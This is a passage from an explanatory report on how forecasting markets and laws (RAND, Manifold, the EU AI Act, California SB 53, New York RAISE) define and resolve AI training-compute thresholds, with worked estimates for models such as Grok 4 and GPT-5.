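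RAND's filters don't divide models cleanly by country. RAND tells readers to find American models by filtering Epoch AI's country field for exactly "United States of America", and non-American models by filtering for entries that do not include the United States. A model built jointly by an American and a French company would pass neither filter. Epoch AI also has a "Multinational" tag for organisations associated with several countries, and a model with only that tag would count as non-American. Google DeepMind is the obvious case to check, because it has its headquarters in London and an American owner. A 55% chance looks high if it rests on Chinese and European companies. Their largest figure in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP is 3.6 × 10^25, for the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus, and the 10^27 threshold is about 28 times higher.

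The fallback also has a gap. RAND Forecasting Initiative staff will consult experts and other research organisations if there is no developer statement and Epoch AI "is no longer providing estimates of training compute". This seems meant for a case in which Epoch AI shuts down or abandons the work. If Epoch AI carries on but leaves the entry for one important model blank, another note says that staff will wait for its estimate, and the rules set no limit on the wait.

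### An estimate close to the line

Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a new model took 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and that its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The threshold is 1.25 times the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between them in standard deviations is:

log(1.25) ÷ log(2) = 0.32

A bell curve has 37% of its area more than 0.32 standard deviations above the centre, so there is a 37% chance that the true figure is above 10^27, even though the question resolves No.

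Epoch AI's "Confident" rating implies a standard deviation of a factor of 1.95, or about two. For each of three estimates, the table gives the probability under each rating that the true figure is above 10^27 operations.

| Estimate | Confident | Likely | Speculative | Result under RAND's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 15% | 31% | 37% | No |
| 8 × 10^26 | 37% | 44% | 46% | No |
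| 1.2 × 10^27 | 61% | 55% | 54% | Yes |

These figures assume that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Larger runs are rarer, so a high estimate is somewhat more likely to be too high than too low, and the true probabilities are probably a little lower.

If Epoch AI's estimate has the same factor-of-two error, an employee who knows that a run took 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and bets on Yes still has a 40% chance of losing, because the estimate may come out below 10^27.

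Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from test scores on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the data in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which would have given the wrong answer to a question about whether the model had passed 10^25.

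### Chinese runs and "credible media reporting"

Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* resolves Yes if there is "credible media reporting" of such a run before 1 January 2027. It accepts news outlets, government reports and academic papers, so it does not rely on a single organisation. The report must specify that the run took place in China and provide a "clear and valid calculation" of the number of operations. The question resolves No if no such report appears in time, or if one does and a credible source later debunks it. If credible sources disagree without reaching a consensus, it resolves as ambiguous.

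Requiring a calculation excludes boasts and rumours, but also most of the evidence that is likely to appear. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* reports that the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a Chinese-made cluster of 50,000 chips. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, each chip would have to average 231 teraFLOP/s, or 60% of the speed that DeepSeek's engineers gave for their H800s. Chinese chips may or may not be able to reach that speed. A report of the cluster's size would not settle the market, because someone would still have to publish the number of operations.

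The location rule also excludes models that Chinese companies train abroad. One automated trader, betting on No in spring 2026, argued that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek increasingly train their models on Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia. Most people who want to know about Chinese AI probably care who trained a model rather than where. Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) asked about the developer instead, with a threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and resolved in May 2024. But a question about export controls might well need the location, since the controls are meant to limit the chips that reach China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that domestic chip production cannot support the largest runs, partly because developers split the supply and many chips have defects. In November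 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* listed a report that put the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the world's largest.

The market stood at 71% in April 2026 and 73% in May, but these prices contain little information. Only 13 people had traded, and an order for 25 units of play money moved the price from 65% to 70%. The traders' arguments were also weak. The trader betting on No took DeepSeek-V3 as the largest Chinese run, which is about 30 times below the threshold, but Epoch AI lists ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. An automated trader betting on Yes put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25. That matches an incorrect estimate Epoch AI produced when testing its method. The true figure, listed in the next column, is 7.9 × 10^24.

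The same rules were hard to apply in an earlier market. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* had a deadline of 1 January 2025, but in June 2025 it was still unresolved, at 77%. The only commenter asked whether GLM-4 counted. Epoch AI estimates 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a version of GLM-4, based on its parameters and training text, so the run probably qualified. But the creator would also have to find a report from before the deadline that gave both a calculation and a location. Traders who bought at 77% were betting on how strictly the creator would read the rules. A version of the market that runs until 2027 was at 82% in April 2025.

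Manifold's *Will the largest machine learning training run (in FLOP)* uses a similar rule to ask whether the largest run as of the end of 2030 took place in the United States. It resolves No if the largest known run was elsewhere or if nobody provides credible evidence that it was in the United States. Its price of 75% therefore combines the chance that the largest run was in the United States with the chance that a company says where it trained its model. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^30 FLOP in China* applies the rules to a threshold 10,000 times higher than 10^26, with a deadline of 2035. One person had traded on it, and the price was 34%.

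### How many models should have passed

Forecasts of model counts suggest that 10^26 operations should by now be an ordinary size for a large run. In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI first projected the largest run of each year from hardware investment, performance per dollar and run length. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest run much as they have been since 2010, drew as many models from that distribution as it expected developers to publish, and counted those above the threshold. In the central case, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, which would require a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Investment levels off at $30 billion in the low case and reaches about $1 trillion in the high case.

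*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a separate forecast for the end of 2028, meant to show regulators how many models their thresholds would cover.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2027 | about 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
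| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's ranges run from its low case to its high case, while Kumar and Manning's are 90% intervals. If the number of models grew at a steady percentage rate between Epoch AI's two dates, its central case would have nearly 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028. That is about 50% more than Kumar and Manning's median, but within their interval. Kumar and Manning also consider thresholds defined relative to the largest run at the time, which would rise as the largest run grew instead of covering more models every year.

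The public record shows far fewer models than these forecasts. In November 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gave figures above 10^26 for only two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and included no models from 2026. Grok 4 is a third model above 10^26, but it is missing from the list. A market on whether the list will show 30 models above 10^26 by January 2027 would probably resolve No, even if the forecast of actual training runs was accurate.

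### What happens when nobody publishes a figure

As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, more than a year after its release. Fivefold annual growth would have taken the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. Neither Epoch AI nor the developers appear to have published training compute for any of the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI still studies these models, and in November it reported on how well GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic, do its own staff's work.

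One possible explanation is that training runs stopped growing, leaving Epoch AI little to record. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending their compute on experiments and more efficient methods instead of larger pre-training runs. Grok 4 was the exception, and evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

But developers have the means to pass 10^27. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in six weeks. The run would take about 700 million GPU-hours and cost $1.4 billion at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A run of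 this size would be a large but affordable part of such a budget, so the missing figures are not evidence that nobody has done one.

Epoch AI's methods also work less well on recent models. Epoch AI does not use test scores to infer the compute of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because extra computation at that stage improves their scores. It also left Gemini 2.0 Pro without an estimate because training methods had improved, so a comparison with older models would have overstated its compute. Eight of the 33 models on its list have no compute figure. Epoch AI includes them because their performance and their developers' resources imply more than 10^25 FLOP, which is good enough for a question about 10^25 but does not show whether they passed 10^27. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute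 each of five leading developers uses, but these combine research, training and inference (running finished models for users), so they cannot show the size of one training run.

The open questions treat this silence in different ways:

| Question | Who must publish | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 10^27 by June 2027 | The developer or Epoch AI | Staff wait, with no stated limit |
| Manifold, 10^26 in China before 2027 | A credible outlet, government or academic paper, with a calculation | No |
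| Manifold, largest run as of 2030 in the United States | A credible source | No |

A default of No is at least a clear rule that traders can account for in their forecasts. Suppose a RAND forecaster is 95% sure that an American company will publish a model above 10^27 before the deadline. To agree with the consensus of 81%, they must think there is about an 85% chance that the developer or Epoch AI would confirm such a model, ignoring any chance of a mistaken Yes. That seems optimistic given the record for 2026. RAND could make the forecast easier to interpret by setting a final date for Epoch AI's estimate, perhaps six months after the deadline, and sending the question to its experts if the entry is still blank.

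## How the European Union and California count training operations

RAND's question on 10^27 FLOP does not specify which stages of training count. Legislators had to specify this, because a company takes on legal duties when its model passes a compute threshold and needs to know when that happens. Question writers can borrow the legislators' definitions, but most of the figures that companies calculate under them stay confidential.

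The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its executive, the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act of 2024. An annex to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how companies should estimate training compute. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

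### Two thresholds and two counts

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine which models the rules cover. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It makes exceptions for narrow models, such as one that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech. The consultation draft suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its examples, small models from universities and research non-profits, were not typical of the models the law should cover.

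The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and presumes that a model above it is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission uses a different count for each threshold. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For the 10^25 threshold, developers must count cumulative compute, which is broader. Question writers who borrow "the Commission's definition of training compute" therefore have to state which count they mean. They should also quote the definition instead of citing its paragraph number, because the main text of the guidelines refers readers to paragraph 115 for a definition that is in paragraph 118.

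### What cumulative compute includes

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. The Commission derives this rule from a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of the Act. The recital covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (having a model write training material) and fine-tuning. The Commission also gives specific cases and warns that the list of exclusions may change.

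| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
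| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the program adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. The adjustments count because they update parameters. The attempts almost certainly count too, either as private training data or as compute that adds to the model's abilities. Under the narrower definition for smaller models, it is less clear whether the attempts count.

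Only some discarded work counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If an experiment in data generation fails and the developer throws away the results, none of its compute counts. A developer that rejects a bad batch, changes its instructions and tries again has to decide which case applies. The Commission excludes exploratory research because such research improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That wording leaves unclear whether the research counts when an AI system runs the experiments and applies the lessons.

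The exclusion for public data also lets developers lower their total, apparently just by publishing the data they generated. The Commission made this exclusion because such data may be impossible to tell apart from everything else on the internet.

Under the rule on earlier models, the cumulative compute of DeepSeek's R1 includes the training of DeepSeek-V3. The Commission also treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, so V3 and R1 would not count separately.

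Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, has the opposite result. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^26 FLOP training a parent model, 2 × 10^24 generating private training data with it, and 6 × 10^24 training a small model on that data. The small model's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, because the parent's training does not count.

### How precise the estimate must be, and when it is due

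Developers may use any method whose result they believe to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission describes two methods, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture, and counts every operation equally regardless of numerical precision. For the architecture-based method, it offers the shortcut 6 × parameters × tokens, using the *total* number of parameters. It limits the shortcut to some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, the shortcut would wrongly put the training run above the systemic-risk threshold.

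The annex gives worked examples for eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, with totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The arithmetic is correct, except that the Commission rounded three results down when the nearest figure was higher. The totals in the two hardware-based examples depend on the assumption of 50% utilisation. One of these, an image model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours, comes to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the lower threshold. At 30% utilisation, it would come to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

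A 30% margin is stricter than the factor of three allowed by Epoch AI's "Confident" rating, but developers know their own hardware and have their own training logs. Even with this margin, if a developer reports anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

Developers must make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If they expect to pass 10^25, they must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring the model's total compute, including after release, and notify the Commission if further training will take it past the threshold.

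A notification can therefore describe a training run that is only planned. The developer might cancel or shrink the run, so a question about whether a company has *notified* a model could resolve Yes months before the model exists, or without it ever existing. A question about finished models needs to require that the training took place.

### When one company modifies another's model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the modified model's legal provider, with duties of its own, if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 19% of V3's training compute, so another company that had done the same work would have stayed below that threshold.

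If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A third of that is 1.7 × 10^26, or 50 times the fallback limit for a model with systemic risk, so a modifier that accepts the estimate could do far more training without becoming the provider than one that considers the figure unknowable.

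The rule also appears to leave a gap near 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The addition is only 31% of the original, so the second company is not the provider. The first company did not do the extra training, so apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. A market on notified models would leave out this model, even though a market on models above 10^25 FLOP could include it.

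### The definitions in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the threshold as "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same number as in the revoked Executive Order 14110. The total covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

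New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definition. Under the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

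Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act had two further tests. A model above 10^26 operations qualified only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million, and any model distilled from a frontier model qualified too. Dropping both tests made the definition easier to use in a market. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on an H100. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour but less than $100 million below about $1.42, so coverage could have depended on the rental price.

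The state definitions are much shorter than the Commission's and leave more to interpretation. They name reinforcement learning, which the Commission's annex does not, but they do not mention synthetic data or merged models. They also count integer operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones, so the totals would differ for a model trained partly in integer arithmetic.

Under New York's wording, a model that a second company fine-tunes from a frontier model is itself a frontier model, because the compute from the original run counts. But the New York State Legislature defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute on the model, and the second company has used only a little. The natural reading is that the second company has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer. A question about how many companies have frontier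 models should specify whether a company must also be a frontier developer to count.

### One model under each definition

The example model uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 for generating training data. The table also shows a version with half as much reinforcement learning. The California totals exclude data generation, on the assumption that it is neither part of the original training run nor a modification of the model.

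| Definition | With 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | With 1.5 × 10^25 | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | Neither |
| California and New York | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^25 | First only |
| EU cumulative, generated data public | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^25 | First only |
| EU cumulative, generated data private | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Both |

Both versions are far above the European threshold of 10^25, so the choice of definition makes no legal difference there, but it decides the outcome of a market with a threshold of 10^26. The first version exceeds 10^26 under every definition except the one that counts only pre-training. The second exceeds it only under the European rule, and only if the developer keeps its generated data private. A court or regulator might decide that the word "include" in the state laws allows data generation to be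 counted, in which case the second version would exceed 10^26 under those laws too.

The Commission's narrower definition could also change the result for the first version. If two-thirds of the reinforcement learning operations were used to generate attempts, and only operations that directly update parameters counted, the total would be 9 × 10^25.

The permitted error can also change how a market resolves. If the first version's true total is 1.2 × 10^26, an honest estimate could be as low as 9.3 × 10^25 and still meet the Commission's standard. A market that settled on that reported number would resolve No.

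For a market that relies on outside estimates, the state definitions are the better starting point. Outsiders rarely know how much a developer spent on generating data, how much of it the developer discarded or whether the rest is public. A writer could add the missing details like this:

*Training compute means all operations used for pre-training and for later training up to the model's release, including the attempts generated during reinforcement learning. It includes the training of any earlier model whose parameters the developer started from or merged. It excludes the generation of other training data.*

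### What becomes public

A European notification contains the number a market would need, but the public does not see it. Developers send notifications through EU SEND, a platform that keeps submissions confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They must also keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources they used. They provide it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but that does not settle a question about compute.

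The Act provides for one public record, a list of models with systemic risk. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission must publish this list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission had published it by late 2026, as no official version has come to light. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when the Commission began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, it released a different list, of more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the Commission also confirmed sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies, but at first did not name any of them.

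Even if the list were complete, a model's presence or absence would not prove which side of 10^25 FLOP it was on. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can also remove the classification from a model above the threshold if it accepts the developer's argument that the model poses no systemic risk. Developers of models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and a model that nobody offers in Europe need not appear.

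The European Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold in 2026 as "currently under review". A contract should therefore state 10^25 FLOP instead of referring to "the EU threshold". It should also quote the counting rules from the July 2025 guidelines in full, because the Commission can amend or withdraw those guidelines.

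The American state laws require developers to publish more information. SB 53 requires them to publish transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The New York State Legislature lists what such a report must contain, including the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of their risk assessments and file a statement with the state that gives their names, addresses, owners and contacts. Neither the report nor the statement has to include the number of operations used in training.

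A transparency report could still settle a yes-or-no question. If a developer states that its model is a "frontier model" as SB 53 defines the term, it has confirmed that training took more than 10^26 operations, even if it gives no number. The resolution criteria should require that explicit statement, not just a report, because New York accepts an ordinary system card (the document many developers publish with a new model) as a transparency report, and developers also publish system cards for models below the threshold.

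## The market on GPT-5's training compute

A question about one named model avoids the need to rank training runs or count how many have passed a threshold, but someone still has to publish a figure for that model. In Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu gave traders six ranges to choose from. These were the prices in June 2025, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5:

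| Training compute of GPT-5 | Price |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1% |
| 5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 10% |
| 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 | 28% |
| 4.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 | 31% |
| 1.4 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 | 22% |
| More than 4 × 10^27 | 7% |

The market's median forecast was roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times the figure for GPT-4. Only 17 people had traded, and they used play money.

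Operations count at any numerical precision, including 8-bit integers. The market settles on OpenAI's own figure or, if it reports none, on the first credible estimate in Epoch AI's database. A figure exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher range. Using the first estimate protects traders from later revisions, but the rules set no standard for "credible" and no deadline for the estimate.

The four middle ranges each span about a factor of three, which is narrow compared with the errors in Epoch AI's estimates. Suppose an estimate falls in the middle of a range on a logarithmic scale. If its uncertainty matches the "Confident" rating, the true figure has a 59% chance of lying in the same range. The chance is about 30% for "Likely" and 21% for "Speculative".

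In one version of the market, two of Besiroglu's ranges overlapped, so a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have fitted both. He later moved the boundaries to make the ranges more even, after a trader had already bet on the old ones. The trader sold and remarked that, luckily, nobody else seemed to have traded in the meantime. On a regulated American exchange, the operator must submit any such change to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), according to a CFTC notice in the Federal Register (2026).

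One trader extrapolated from Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimated had used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute used in the largest runs was doubling about every five months, and the trader expected GPT-5 to follow four to seven months after Grok 3. This gives between 8 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 10^27. GPT-5 came out six months after Grok 3, within the expected period. But the trend describes whichever run is the largest at the time, and OpenAI could give the name GPT-5 to a smaller one.

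It is unclear whether Besiroglu has resolved the market. The closest thing to a figure is in the notes to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which put GPT-5's training compute at about a fifth of Grok 4's. That would be roughly 10^26 FLOP, in a range that traders had given a 10% chance. But the rules require an entry in the database, so a remark in a newsletter would not satisfy them.

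### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered GPT with around 100 times as much compute as the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a large model released in February 2025. Epoch AI considers this very likely, although it has no exact figure for either model.

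This happened because OpenAI moved its effort from pre-training to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found ways to greatly improve models with reinforcement learning on problems that need long reasoning. Tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training one. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train instead costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train.

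Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model because the model has to attempt so many tasks. People also have to design those tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

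All of this is inferred from outside OpenAI. The estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks. The dollar figures only illustrate the ratio, since Epoch AI's notes suggest that GPT-4.5 cost nearly as much as Grok 4, or close to $500 million. The conclusion applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A market on the compute used to *develop* GPT-5 would probably have shown an increase over GPT-4.5, even though the compute used to *train* it fell.

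The shift also makes it more important to specify which training stages count. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. If a developer started with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, and only post-training grew, it would make up 9% of the total after four months and half after eight. Counting only pre-training would therefore miss 1% of the compute at the start and half of it eight months later.

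Post-training compute cannot keep growing that fast for much more than a year, because it would soon match the compute used in the rest of training. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but nobody can check the prediction because there are no published compute figures for them.

### Which training counts as GPT-5's

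OpenAI released GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one of them. Besiroglu's question refers to the operations "used to train GPT-5", as if GPT-5 were one model from one training run.

Traders on Manifold's *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns?* had anticipated some of these difficulties, asking what would happen if OpenAI released GPT-5 in stages or never disclosed its compute. The market's creator said the market might have to resolve N/A if OpenAI released neither GPT-5 nor something that nearly everyone would accept as equivalent. One participant suggested using the price OpenAI charges for access to the model in place of missing compute figures. That would be a poor substitute, because the price depends on the cost of running the model and on OpenAI's profit margin.

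A developer can also start from a base model it pre-trained for an earlier product, so the new training may be only a small part of the total. Distillation can have an even larger effect. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger BERT's abilities with 3% as much training compute. Including BERT's own training would raise DistilBERT's total from 3% to 103% of BERT's compute.

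Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It makes a fast model from this with another 10^25 and a reasoning model with another 4 × 10^25. Both also learn from the outputs of an older model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. These numbers are invented, but they show how far the answer can move between Besiroglu's ranges:

| What counts | Total FLOP | Range in the market |
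|---|---|---|
| New training of the reasoning model | 4 × 10^25 | Fewer than 5 × 10^25 |
| Fast model and its base | 1.3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Reasoning model and its base | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Both models and their shared base | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Both models, their base and the older model | 4.7 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 |

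The European rules on earlier models and distillation would settle most of this in advance. If a product has several models, a market would also have to specify which one counts, for example the one with the most training compute.

### A market on the first ASL-3 model

Before anyone can resolve Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?*, someone must also decide which model it is about. Anthropic sorts AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 is for models dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, for example because they could help someone make a biological weapon.

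In November 2025, the market's creator chose Claude Opus 4.5, after finding Anthropic's system cards "fairly confusing" about which models had qualified. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May, but as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. The choice matters because Epoch AI estimates Opus 4's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the creator had chosen that model and accepted the estimate, the market could have resolved at once, probably to 10^26, an option that stood at only 6%. In February 2026, the creator was still waiting for a credible figure for Opus 4.5, and the market does not close until the year 9999.

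Other parts of the rules are better. They refer to version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety levels, so later changes to the levels do not affect the market. If traders disagree about whether a report is credible, the creator can hold a one-week poll, and the method in Epoch AI's latest report settles disputes about how to count operations. But the options are single numbers, such as 10^26 and 3 × 10^26, and the rules do not explain how to round. For example, 1.9 × 10^26 is closer to 10^26 on a linear scale but to 3 × 10^26 on a logarithmic scale.

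### Why equal counts from different years are unequal

Even when FLOP counts are correct, models from different years can have similar counts but different capabilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data.

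To compare models from different years, they adjust the count:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods and data have reduced the compute needed for a given level of capability since a reference year. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, a 2026 run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 terms, because a developer using 2024 methods would have needed nine times as many operations to get the same result.

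The gain is hard to estimate. The best-known figure, 3× a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Besiroglu, Anson Ho and others. The paper covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, before the new kinds of post-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6× a year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

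C = k × log(F) + b

Here *k* is how much the score rises with more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average across families of Meta's Llama models. Models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The annual efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But the result depends heavily on which family is used to estimate *k*. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1× to 50×.

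The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. For several scores on a benchmark index, it tracks how the least compute needed to reach each score fell over time. The median result is a 16× reduction per year, and a weighted average is about 60×. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train a small model on the outputs of the model they are trying to match.

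The table shows what happens to a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 if each rate holds for two years.

| Gain per year | Gain over two years | Effective compute in 2024 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (low end of the 6× estimate) | 1× | 10^26 FLOP |
| 3× | 9× | 9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6× | 36× | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 16× (catch-up, median) | 256× | 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 50× (high end of the 6× estimate) | 2,500× | 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP |
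| 60× (catch-up, weighted average) | 3,600× | 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP |

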